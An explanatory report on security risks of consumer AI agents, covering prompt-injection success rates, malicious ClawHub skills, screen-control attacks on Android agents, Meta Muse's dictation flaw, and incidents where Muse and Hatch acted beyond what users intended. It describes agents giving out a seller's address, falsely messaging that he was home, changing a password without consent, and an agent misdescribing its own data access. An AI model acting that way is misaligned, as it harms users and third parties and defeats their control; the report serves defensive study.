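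Sol was the weakest of three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, whereas Anthropic's card describes the other variants as less robust than Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August 2026 update, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The companies used different attacks and scoring, so a developer choosing a model for a phone assistant can't safely rely on either ranking alone.

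Google is harder to compare with other developers because VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for Gemini 3 when it reviewed developers' safety documents in spring 2026. The best-documented attacks on home devices involve the Gemini product line.

An attack that rarely works on the first attempt can become much more likely to succeed when it is repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older benchmark of very strong attacks, Opus 4.5 was breached 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Repetition helped less than it would have if the attempts had been independent, in which case a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. This suggests that some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts.

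An attacker can also target many people once each instead of one person repeatedly. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same invitation to more users costs almost nothing. If the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 held for real assistants, sending one invitation to each of 10,000 users would produce about 20 successes. Whether those successes opened any windows would depend on what each assistant could control and which actions needed approval.

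### How a hostile plugin inherits the agent's authority

An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill the user installs, and it does so with whatever access it already has. A hostile plugin therefore doesn't need to disguise its instructions as data.

The main example is OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose plugins share a process with its gateway. Its users download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw in February. It found that third-party skills ran with the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its persistent memory. That memory stored user commands, web page text and skill output in the same way, without recording which to trust. OpenClaw could also delete files, use stored credentials and send data out without approval.

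Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions, so it does not have to steal a password first. The mail or banking service would receive a request from the user's own assistant. If that assistant also controlled a paired camera or a smart lock, a skill could presumably control them too, although the malicious skills Unit 42 describes mainly targeted money and credentials.

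MITRE's report describes a January 2026 proof of concept in which researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt. Once the agent ran the skill, the prompt let them execute any code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. MITRE does not say how many of those downloads came from genuine users rather than the researchers.

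Attackers could also change approval settings. In another case that MITRE examined, a user who clicked a malicious link could give an attacker access to OpenClaw's configuration. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the agent's protected environment. The attack did not require a malicious skill, but it removed a safeguard that might have limited what such a skill could do.

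Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had introduced automated screening, and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and installed software that steals data from Macs. Another delivered similar software inside a file so large that many scanners would skip it.

The other two skills did their damage through the agent's ordinary work. One offered financial advice but fetched its list of about 60 products from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. It also told the agent to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The other skill got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate a token's price. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and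 banned the accounts.

### How many skills are malicious?

Published counts of malicious skills differ widely. For the first wave, in early 2026, Unit 42 cites Bitdefender Labs, which reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, and Koi Security, which documented 341 malicious skills. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9%. At Bitdefender's rate, about 430 of them would have been malicious.

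The audits covered different samples and used different tests. *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against OWASP's list of risks, while Bitdefender counted malicious payloads. Timing probably matters too, because a few attackers can change the total quickly. More than 300 of Koi's 341 skills followed one pattern, and Unit 42 mentions a publisher that put the same payload into most of its skills. A count made before such a campaign, or after ClawHub cleaned it up, would be much lower.

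*ClawdPwned* also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information and 90.5% involved excessive agency. Neither percentage can be a share of 49 skills, since 45 out of 49 is 91.8% and 46 out of 49 is 93.9%. The audit must have calculated them from a different total, so they are hard to compare with its main count.

The Bitdefender and Koi figures date from before ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many malware scanners. The five malicious skills Unit 42 found show that some still got past the new checks. But Unit 42 was looking for threats rather than sampling at random, so we can't use its findings to estimate what share of skills on the marketplace were malicious after screening began.

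## What changes when an agent operates the phone or computer itself?

The attacks on Gemini used functions that Google built into the assistant, such as listing events or opening a link. An agent that controls the screen doesn't need a separate function for each app. It can use almost any app on the device as the owner would, by reading the display and tapping or typing.

### How screen control works

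*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on a computer and operate a connected Android phone. If the user asks the agent to message Alice, it requests a screenshot, and its software marks the buttons and text fields with numbered boxes. A model that can interpret images then chooses an action, such as tapping item 3 or typing "hello", and the software turns it into touch coordinates or keystrokes. The loop is the same as the phone assistant's, except that each pass begins with a new screenshot.

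These agents reach the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a connection meant for developers testing apps. The user has to switch on USB or wireless debugging first. Agents can also use Android's accessibility services, which exist to support tools such as screen readers. An accessibility service provides the accessibility tree, a structured list of the text, buttons and other elements on the screen. Assistants that come with the phone, such as Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi, have system privileges and need neither workaround.

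### What happens to app permissions

If the phone assistant controls the screen, it can send SMS messages even when the user has refused it permission to do so. It can open the messaging app, type the text and tap "send". The operating system allows this because the user has given the messaging app its own SMS permission.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this exact case, but it follows from how such agents work. One of their sample tasks is to find a video on YouTube and share it through WeChat. The agent needs no special access to either app, because the user is already logged in to both.

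In a capability hypergraph, refusing the SMS permission removes "send message" from the agent's starting set, but the agent can still reach it through an arc from {control screen, messaging app installed}. Similar arcs connect screen control to the functions of the camera, map, banking and smart-home apps. An accurate capability set for this agent therefore includes every app on the phone and that app's permissions and accounts. Installing a banking app extends what the agent can do, even if the agent's own settings stay the same.

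Android still keeps each app's files and memory separate, but the agent carries information between apps through the display, as a person does when copying an address from an email into a map. Android's designers could assume that a person would decide what to carry. Password prompts don't necessarily return that decision to a person, because users may give the agent their passwords along with the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill and includes the payment password in the request.

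### Seven attacks on five phone agents

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published tests of five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They assumed that a malicious app was already running on the phone alongside the agent. The app had no control over the operating system, the agent's software or its model. They ran each attack 20 times per agent, using two ordinary phones.

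| Attack | Access the malicious app needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing very faint text over the screen | Drawing over other apps | Six models read text at 2% opacity in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Placing text behind the screen's rounded corners | Drawing over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Showing a fake login screen | Accessibility service | All five agents entered the user's credentials |
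| Altering a saved screenshot | Shared storage | Worked on four agents in 19 or 20 of 20 trials |
| Copying text on its way to the phone's keyboard | None | Worked on three agents |
| Reading text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | Worked on all five agents |
| Running commands on the connected computer | Depends on how the text reaches the agent | Worked on four agents |

Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 to all of them.

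The attack that needed no permission worked because some agents send text to the phone as an unprotected broadcast, a system message that any app can register to receive. Open-AutoGLM sends all its text this way. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA do so only when the text contains characters their usual method can't handle, such as accented letters. An app with no permissions could therefore read part or all of a private message while the agent was writing it.

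The researchers also combined three of the attacks against AppAgent while it carried out a request to message Alice on WeChat. Faint text made the agent wait before its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the file. The altered picture contained text for the agent to type, and the computer executed part of that text as a command. The command only created a harmless file, but the demonstration showed a phone app using the agent as a confused deputy to run a command on a different machine.

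Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack needs only access to shared storage, but the attack they demonstrated also used the permission to draw over other apps. Neither permission would suggest to a user that the app could run commands on her computer.

In the faint-text trials, a model succeeded if it could read the phrase "This is a line of text". The results show that hidden text reliably reaches the model, but not that the model will obey it. Claude Opus 4.5 read the faint text every time, yet it resisted injection better than any other model in the public competition Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

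The attacks also work only if the malicious app is already on the phone, debugging is on, and the agent is in the middle of a task. Zhang and colleagues did not test iPhones or the assistants that phone makers build in, and they note that commercial agents may have undocumented defences. Zidong Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using the techniques outside controlled tests. The projects' maintainers had not answered the team's private reports, and the outlet found the vulnerable code still in place in all five projects on 17 July.

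One variant of the attack might work without a malicious app. An attacker could hide instructions in the colours of a picture and send the picture through a messaging app, where the agent would capture it in a screenshot. The researchers showed that models can read text hidden this way, but they did not measure the full attack.

### What the agent reads and the user can't see

A screenshot records the exact colour of every pixel, including differences too slight for a person to notice. It also captures the areas hidden by the rounded corners and camera cutout on most phones. On a Google Pixel 4, one corner hides a strip about 78 pixels wide, which is enough room for a short command.

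The accessibility tree can differ from the visible screen even more. An app can put text in the tree without drawing it on the screen, so the agent may receive hidden text while a user watching it work sees only an ordinary app.

This gap also affects approvals. Open-AutoGLM asks for confirmation when its model judges an action to be sensitive, but false information on the screen can change that judgement. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing the decision to ask on the action itself. Even that would not stop the attacks that copy text, because the user may have approved the message that the malicious app is reading.

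Some of the other weaknesses have simple fixes. MobA sends screenshots straight to the computer without saving a file that another app could alter, and Open-AutoGLM passes text in a form the computer won't execute as a command, but neither project does both. The corners of the screenshot are harder to deal with. Software can mask them before the model receives the image, but Zhang and colleagues consider this a workaround.

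### Hostile text in notes, contacts and web pages

In *Not an A11y* (August 2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues tested how phone agents respond to hostile text in everyday content. Their benchmark covers nine routes for such text, including notifications, web pages, calendar events, notes and contacts. For eight of them, the text was an instruction to open Android's settings, find the phone's build number and include it in the agent's answer. The build number is harmless, but fetching it shows that text in one app can send the agent into another.

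The researchers ran 420 trials on physical phones, using two agent frameworks and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They recorded whether the hostile text influenced the agent's plan, whether the agent took at least one unauthorised action, and whether it completed the attack.

| Framework and model | Influenced the plan | Unauthorised action | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
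| MobileRun, Gemma4:31B | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma4:31B | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6:35B | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6:35B | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

MobileRun can store guides to particular apps, which gives attackers a route that Mobile-Use doesn't have. Tampering with a guide succeeded in every trial. Without those trials, MobileRun's average completion rates fall to 80% with Gemma and about 49% with Qwen. The choice of framework therefore made little difference with Gemma but a large one with Qwen.

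In one test, the user asked for the details of a contact named "Mom", and the hostile text was in the contact's notes field. On MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 85% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. Limiting the agent to the contacts app would not have kept the text out, because the agent had to read that field to answer the question, but it would have prevented the attack's second step, which required leaving the app.

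Deivasigamani and colleagues also hid text in the accessibility tree of a test app. The text did not appear in screenshots, so checking one against the tree could have exposed the trick. Yet Gemma completed the attack in all ten trials when MobileRun used both screenshots and the tree, compared with nine out of ten when it used the tree alone. Using both sources does not protect an agent unless something compares them.

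These rates are rough. Each combination of route, model and configuration had only five trials, all on one family of devices, and traces of earlier trials may have affected later ones. The benchmark also included no commercial models.

A fixed benchmark can also understate the risk if the agent never opens the page that contains the hostile text. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing system that first observes an agent performing a task normally. The system then chooses a page on the agent's route, writes hostile text to suit it, and revises the text based on the agent's responses, with up to 15 attempts per task.

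The 83 attacks span 12 apps. In 44 of them, the hostile instruction is in ordinary content such as an email or a product description. The other 39 show a fake dialog box, as an unofficial copy of a popular app might. The attacks targeted Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with a second model that locates items on the screen, and GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with second model | GUI-Owl |
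|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misses text that an expert placed | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Agent misses text that MobileProbe placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Attack succeeds with templates from older benchmarks | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Attack succeeds with MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Better placement explains little of the difference in success, because the templates used the locations that MobileProbe had chosen. Revision mattered much more, since without it the success rate against Gemini fell from 85.1% to 28.5%. An agent that resists a standard set of attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who can keep revising attacks against it.

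The 85% figure counts a task as a success if any of up to 15 attempts succeeds, so it is not the share of hostile messages that would work. A real attacker would also need a copy of the agent and a similar task to practise on. For the fake dialogs, success meant the agent tapped "Accept", whether or not any damage followed.

The results for attacks meant to disrupt the user's task are also doubtful. The researchers judged the text-based attacks by whether the agent failed the task, but Gemini failed about 45% of tasks without any attack. Attacks on confidentiality and integrity avoid this problem, and they succeeded against Gemini 88.9% and 91.7% of the time, respectively. They are also hard to notice, because Gemini still finished the user's task after 68.1% of these successful attacks on tasks it could normally complete.

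Attacks succeeded more often on tasks that crossed several apps than on tasks within one app (90.8% versus 77.8% for Gemini). Jin and colleagues suggest that frequent switching between apps makes it harder for the agent to judge what is on the screen. They did not test this explanation, and tasks that cross several apps may differ in other ways.

### The dictation flaw in Meta's Muse

A flaw in Muse, Meta's personal assistant, shows how control of one agent can extend across several devices. Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud and acts through the accounts a user connects. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the Mac version, released on 17 September, could also read local files, messages, notes and calendars with the user's permission. Four days after the release, Patrick Wardle, founder of the Mac security organisation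 Objective-See, disclosed a way to take control of it.

When a user dictated a request, the Mac app sent the recording to Meta's servers along with an authentication token, a temporary key to the user's Muse session. A hidden setting determined where the recording went. According to Infobae's *Meta corrigió de urgencia una falla crítica en Muse* (2026), Meta's developers had intended the setting for debugging, but any program already running on the Mac could change it without special permission or a warning from the operating system. An attacker could redirect the recording to another server, collect the token and then send commands to Muse.

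Wardle used Muse to write malicious files to the Mac's disk and take pictures with its camera. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* reports that in many of his demonstrations, even an alert user would have seen no sign that anything was happening. The stolen token also gave access to the user's chat history, according to Хакер's *В ИИ-помощнике Meta Muse обнаружили серьезную уязвимость* (2026). Through an iPhone linked to the same account, Wardle obtained a precise location, started a search for nearby Bluetooth devices and retrieved a list of smart-home commands, though this does not prove that he could have run them.

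The attacker first had to run code on the victim's Mac. Wardle pointed out that this doesn't require installing malware, because a scam called ClickFix persuades people to paste a harmful command into the Mac's Terminal app. The attack also worked only if the victim used dictation, and the attacker could reach only the services and devices the victim had connected to Muse.

Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed on 22 September that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw a local privilege escalation, meaning a program already on the computer could gain more access than it should have. Meta said the practical risk was low because the attacker needed malicious code on the device.

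Singleton's description is accurate, but Meta's assessment of the risk omits what the attacker gained. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit* explains that malware would normally have to obtain each permission itself, but here it could use the permissions the victim had already given Muse. It could also reach an iPhone on which the attacker had installed nothing.

Columbus notes that the flaw did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud, which store users' credentials out of the agent's reach and check its actions in connected services. Those protections limit what the agent can do by itself, but they are presumably less useful when an attacker holds the user's token, because the attacker's orders then appear to come from the user. Wardle argued that processing speech on the Mac with Apple's own software would have eliminated this route of attack.

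### Signal's objection to system-level agents

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind Signal, told Bloomberg (2026) in Davos that building agents more deeply into devices was "pretty perilous" for such services. She argued that an agent needs access to data from many apps to act for a user, and that this data collects in the agent's context. An attacker who hijacks the agent can read the messages there without breaking the encryption. Whittaker described this as "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

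She referred to agents with root permissions, which give complete control of a device, but her argument doesn't depend on root access. The phones in Zhang and colleagues' tests were not rooted, and the agents could still read whatever appeared on the screen. Signal has to display messages there in readable form for its users.

The user chose to install the agent and may want help with her messages, but her choice also affects the people who write to her. They may have picked Signal to keep a conversation private, and they have no way of knowing that an agent is reading it.

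An app that blocked screenshots to protect its messages would hinder agents that rely on pictures, but MobileRun can work from the accessibility tree alone. If the app also kept its messages out of the tree, blind users could no longer read them with a screen reader. App developers therefore can't easily shut out agents by themselves. The operating system would need to distinguish an agent from a screen reader and let an app, or its user, treat them differently.

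Online services face a similar problem. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, saying the agent had not identified itself as an AI and that Meta had no permission to use the site this way. Amazon can enforce its rules on its own servers, but a messaging app on the user's phone depends on the operating system to report whether the user or an agent is tapping the screen.

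## Can the combination cause harm without an attacker?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse agreed to sell his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and, while the buyer was waiting outside, sent a message saying Robb was there. Robb found out late that night. No attacker had tricked the agent. According to an Associated Press report that KSL published in October, Muse could disclose the address because of permissions Robb himself had granted.

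### One sale, step by step

Robb had listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes his screenshots of the chat. In them, the seller's side tells the buyer where to collect the keyboard, and the buyer says he will come between 8 and 10 that evening. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* gives the agreed price as $10.

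*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) relays what Muse told Robb about the rest of the evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and messaged several times. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply saying "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

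| Step | What allowed it | Missing approval or check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting $10 | Permission to message buyers | Robb's agreement to the price |
| Giving out the address | The same permission, and a reply template containing the address | Robb's agreement to tell this buyer |
| Arranging an evening pickup | Permission to message buyers | Robb's agreement to the time |
| Replying "Yep I'm here!" | Permission to message buyers | A check that Robb was at home |
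| Apologising and offering another day | Permission to message buyers | Robb's agreement to the message |

Every step was a message, so one permission appears to have covered them all. The agent's software could treat agreeing to a price and revealing a home address as the same operation, although they have very different consequences for the seller.

Meta handles purchases more strictly. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, each purchase needs a separate approval even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. But a seller can agree to a deal in a chat without reaching a checkout, so a rule tied to purchases would not have stopped this deal.

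### What Robb had allowed

When the story first spread, David Singleton of Meta said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

Robb later went through the records with Meta's team, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. He added that the agent had offered him a choice during setup between one-time and lasting permission to message Marketplace buyers, and he chose "Allow Always". He had also put his pickup address in the template for those messages. He still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer.

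The agent could reveal where Robb lived only because it had both the stored address and permission to send messages. One click on "Allow Always" covered messages to every later buyer, which removed the approval step that might have stopped this.

Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy rules. According to Robb, the company also promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly. The details of what he had allowed come mostly from Robb, but they are more credible because they weaken his original complaint.

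The permission to send messages doesn't explain everything that went wrong. For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which the permission didn't entitle it to do. Meta acknowledged the pricing error to the Associated Press.

The claim that Robb was at home was a different sort of mistake. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes Muse telling him that it should stop the automatic replies from saying this "when I can't verify that". Access to his location might have prevented the error, but Muse sends messages unasked and could then have disclosed his location too.

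According to TechRadar, the buyer had driven for half an hour and could not reliably tell which messages came from software. Robb suggested labelling the software's messages "Sent By Muse", which would at least have warned the buyer that the assurance did not come from a person.

### Three kinds of unauthorised use

People often say an agent acted "without permission", but this can mean several things:

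- The agent exceeded its permissions by reaching data or functions that no grant covered.
- The agent used a valid permission for a purpose the user did not intend.
- The user misunderstood the grant, and the agent did something that the setting really did allow.

If an agent exceeds its permissions, the operating system or the agent's software has a flaw, and engineers can look for the missing check. If it misuses a valid permission, both may be working correctly, and the action violates only the user's request. If the user's expectations were wrong from the start, the remedy is a clearer prompt or a narrower permission.

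Misuse and misunderstanding can be hard to separate because a log records what the user clicked but not what she thought it meant. One useful test is whether a careful reader of the permission prompt could have foreseen the action. Someone who lets an agent send messages from a template containing her address could foresee that buyers would receive it. By this test, the disclosure of Robb's address was mainly a misunderstanding, while the offer below his minimum price was misuse.

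Robb's expectation was still reasonable. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* cites Meta as saying that Muse asks permission for sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. A user who had read that could easily assume that Muse would ask separately before agreeing to a deal, whatever he had chosen for messages.

### From an inbox to other accounts

Permission to read email can let an agent do much more than a user expects. In *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, Kumari relays a report by The Information about a consumer agent that Meta employees were testing under the internal codename Hatch. In August 2026, an employee reported that Hatch had accessed Gmail and then changed the password for an account on a health-tracking website without consent.

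Kumari does not explain how Hatch changed the password, but an ordinary reset would have been enough. Many websites email a reset link to the account's registered address, and anyone who can open the link can choose a new password. An agent needs to read email to get the link and browse the web to fill in the form. With both abilities, it can take over the account even if the user never gave it the old password.

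This appears to be misuse under the foreseeability test, because a user who lets an agent read her email would not normally expect it to change her password on a health website.

The Information also reported several other incidents during testing:

- Hatch sent an email without permission.
- It transferred travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the task the employee expected.
- It directed an employee to order from a scam website.
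- It revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set up for testing.

The scam website involved someone dishonest, though not necessarily anyone who had attacked the agent. The other incidents needed no outsider at all.

Meta reportedly responded with a "hard gate" that makes Hatch pause for approval before some sensitive actions. It also added checks for fraudulent sites and a separate vault for password-reset links and the one-time codes that websites use to confirm a login. The vault directly addresses the combined risk, because it can keep those links and codes away from an agent that still needs to read the rest of the inbox.

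Login codes create a similar problem for Instinct, a personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. Instinct runs a browser on a cloud computer and uses the accounts its user connects. Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software, reports in *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* that Instinct normally logs in to a website with the user's saved credentials and texts the user if the site asks for a code.

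When an agent needs a code from the user to continue, the user's reply acts as an approval. But if the website emails the code and the agent can read the inbox, the agent can get the code without asking, and the second check no longer depends on the user. Reset links and emailed codes both rely on only the account's owner reading the inbox, which stops being true when an agent has email access, even if the agent is working as designed.

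Early users of Instinct also reported problems with email. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, citing TechCrunch, mentions a user whose assistant sent an email without prior consent. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page lists another case, in which the product founder Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account and it summarised emails from that account three hours later.

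According to the database entry, this does not show continued access to Gmail. Instinct had kept copies of Vo's emails for later searches, and the last stored email reportedly dated from before she disconnected Gmail. The assistant could still use these copies after she withdrew the permission. An accurate capability set therefore has to include stored data as well as current permissions. Otherwise, an agent that has lost access to an inbox but can still send messages would appear unable to disclose anything from it.

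An agent can also misuse a permission by repeating an allowed action too often. Fingerprint describes how an investor asked the AI assistant Instinct to book a table at a popular New York restaurant. According to a CNN report quoted by Fingerprint, Instinct contacted the booking service Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Resy deactivated the investor's account and later reinstated it.

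### Did Muse read a journalist's private messages?

On 19 September, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, claimed that Muse was reading his private messages. Meta disputes the claim. If Aten's account is right, this is the clearest case here of an agent exceeding its permissions.

The Tom's Hardware article *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* describes Aten's evidence. He had installed Muse on a Mac mini and an iPhone. After he exchanged texts with a podcast cohost about the new iPhone and his decision to keep last year's model, Muse suggested the subject as an article and offered to research it.

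Aten asked Muse where its information about the conversation came from. Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the information to the iPhone app. It also said that it could not see his chat histories. Aten investigated and found that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

Muse's explanation is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own workings whether or not it is true. The sync is stronger evidence. Notifications often include the text of a message, so they could explain how Muse learned the topic, but not why it was working through a database of that size.

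Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in". He wrote that a user would have to enable both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read other apps' protected files. Aten says he enabled neither. Both sides seem to agree that Muse should have needed permission, but they disagree about whether Aten gave it.

A record of the Mac's settings at the time would help show how Muse reached the database. If both settings were off, Muse used a route that neither Meta nor Apple should have allowed. If they were on, Aten may have enabled them without realising what they covered, which would make his case more like Robb's. Tom's Hardware thought it unlikely that access had been granted by accident but said it was unclear how Muse had gained it.

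The dictation flaw that Patrick Wardle disclosed two days later is a separate matter, because exploiting it required hostile code on the Mac. On 2 October, Apple announced new Mac controls for agents that access mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". The announcement suggests that Apple thought the existing prompts were inadequate, but it does not confirm Aten's claim, because Apple named no agent or developer.

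### How common are these cases?

These are individual reports, and it is unknown how many tasks the agents performed in total. Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* cites an estimate by the research company Apptopia that people installed Muse about 2.8 million times in its first 12 days. Fingerprint says Instinct reportedly passed 100,000 users in September. Neither figure shows how often the agents sent messages or used an inbox, so dividing the known incidents by either one would not give a meaningful failure rate.

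The AI Incident Database makes individual cases easier to find, but it depends on people noticing and reporting problems. The people in these cases were unusually well placed to do both. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, notes that Robb regularly reviews consumer technology, and he expected to be "a guinea pig" in the experiment. Aten writes about technology and keeps a separate Mac for testing agents. Other users may have had similar problems without recognising or publicising them, although a single dramatic case can also make a rare failure seem common.

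Kumari cites a study discussed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that does report a rate. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, during cybersecurity challenges at the UK AI Security Institute. Some agents tried to deceive or target real people, and others tried to plant malicious code. Because the agents had been given hacking problems, we can't use this rate to estimate how often a household assistant will give away an address while selling a keyboard.

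Meta is better placed to estimate that rate for Muse. Singleton's statement shows that the company had investigated similar reports before Robb's, and Mint says Muse keeps an activity trail. Meta could compare the number of actions users complained about with the number of similar actions Muse took, although that would miss any disclosures users never discovered.

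## How often do harmless plugins combine into a dangerous set?

Spera's theorem shows that safe plugins can form a dangerous set, but not how often real plugins do. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues set out to count these sets among skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, using a measurement system called SkillReact.

### From 1,520 skills to 211,575 pairs

The researchers tried to download 5,128 ClawHub entries and got 1,520. Faults in their crawler caused many of the failures. When they retried 286 of the failed downloads, 269 worked. They kept the original 1,520 and assumed, without being able to check, that the missing skills had similar abilities.

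A program then searched each skill's instructions and code for fixed text patterns indicating any of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables (settings that often include secret keys), starting other programs, using credentials, and collecting system information.

Wang and colleagues also listed ten forbidden combinations. For example, file reading combined with outgoing network access counts as data exfiltration. Outgoing network access combined with file writing and the ability to start programs counts as a dropper, which downloads and runs other software.

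Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57.2%) matched a forbidden combination on their own. The researchers set these aside because a scanner that checks one skill at a time could catch them. They called the other 651 "individually safe", meaning only that none matched any of the ten combinations alone.

Those 651 skills form 651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575 pairs. For each pair, the program merged the two lists of capabilities and checked the ten combinations again. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Most of these (71.6%) matched data exfiltration, because skills that read files and skills that use the network are both common.

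### Why 22.25% is a ceiling

The program is designed to miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A web address in a skill's code is enough to count as outgoing network access, and the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as credential access. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its labels matched the program's only slightly more often than chance would predict (an average kappa of 0.17). For file reading, which accounts for many of the flagged pairs, kappa was 0.03.

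Even if its labels are correct, a flagged pair may have the capabilities needed for harm but not plausibly cause it. The researchers therefore audited a sample of 20 hits for each of the ten forbidden combinations, where a hit is one pair matched to one combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each hit, and a person then reviewed it. A hit counted as real if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible.

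Of the 200 hits, 39 passed. After weighting each combination by how common it was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of all hits were real, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

The estimate depends heavily on a few verdicts. Only 2 of the 20 data-exfiltration hits passed, but that combination makes up 42.7% of all hits, so one more pass would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points. The auditor also saw both models' verdicts before deciding, and never overruled them on the 159 hits where the models agreed with each other. The models may have been right each time, or their verdicts may have influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues say the study needs a second auditor who judges the hits without seeing the models' verdicts.

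The 22.25% is an upper bound only for pairs of skills and these ten combinations. It excludes dangers that need three skills and any harm not on the list.

### From hits to pairs

The audit measured hits, but a user wants to know about pairs. One pair can match several combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits, or about 1.7 each. If 18.2% of the hits are real, that makes about 14,400, but the audit doesn't show how many pairs they belong to.

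If 100 flagged pairs had 168 hits, about 30 of those hits would be real. The number of risky pairs depends on how those 30 are distributed across the pairs.

| Distribution of the real hits | Risky pairs per 100 flagged | Share of all 211,575 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each one belongs to a different pair | About 30 | 6.8% |
| A pair's hits are all real or all false, however many it has | About 18 | 4.05% |
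| Each risky pair has three | About 10 | 2.3% |

The first two rows correspond to projections by Wang and colleagues, and the third is an added illustration. Their estimate of about 4% depends on the assumption in the second row, which they did not test. They warn that the true figure could be lower because some combinations contain others. For example, a pair that can use credentials, read files and send data out matches three of the ten combinations.

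A user with 15 skills picked at random from the 651 would have 105 pairs, and at a rate of 4.05%, about four of them would be risky on average. Real users choose skills that suit their work, so their figure could be higher or lower. If the 15 came from all 1,520 skills, eight or nine would probably match a forbidden combination on their own, at least according to the program's generous labels.

### Do agents use the combinations?

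Wang and colleagues also tested how models respond to a flagged pair. They gave each model the text of two real skills that together matched the dropper combination, then directly asked it to download and run a file. In a controlled rerun with nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

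They tested whether the pair itself made a difference by giving the same request to six models from other developers and changing only the installed skills.

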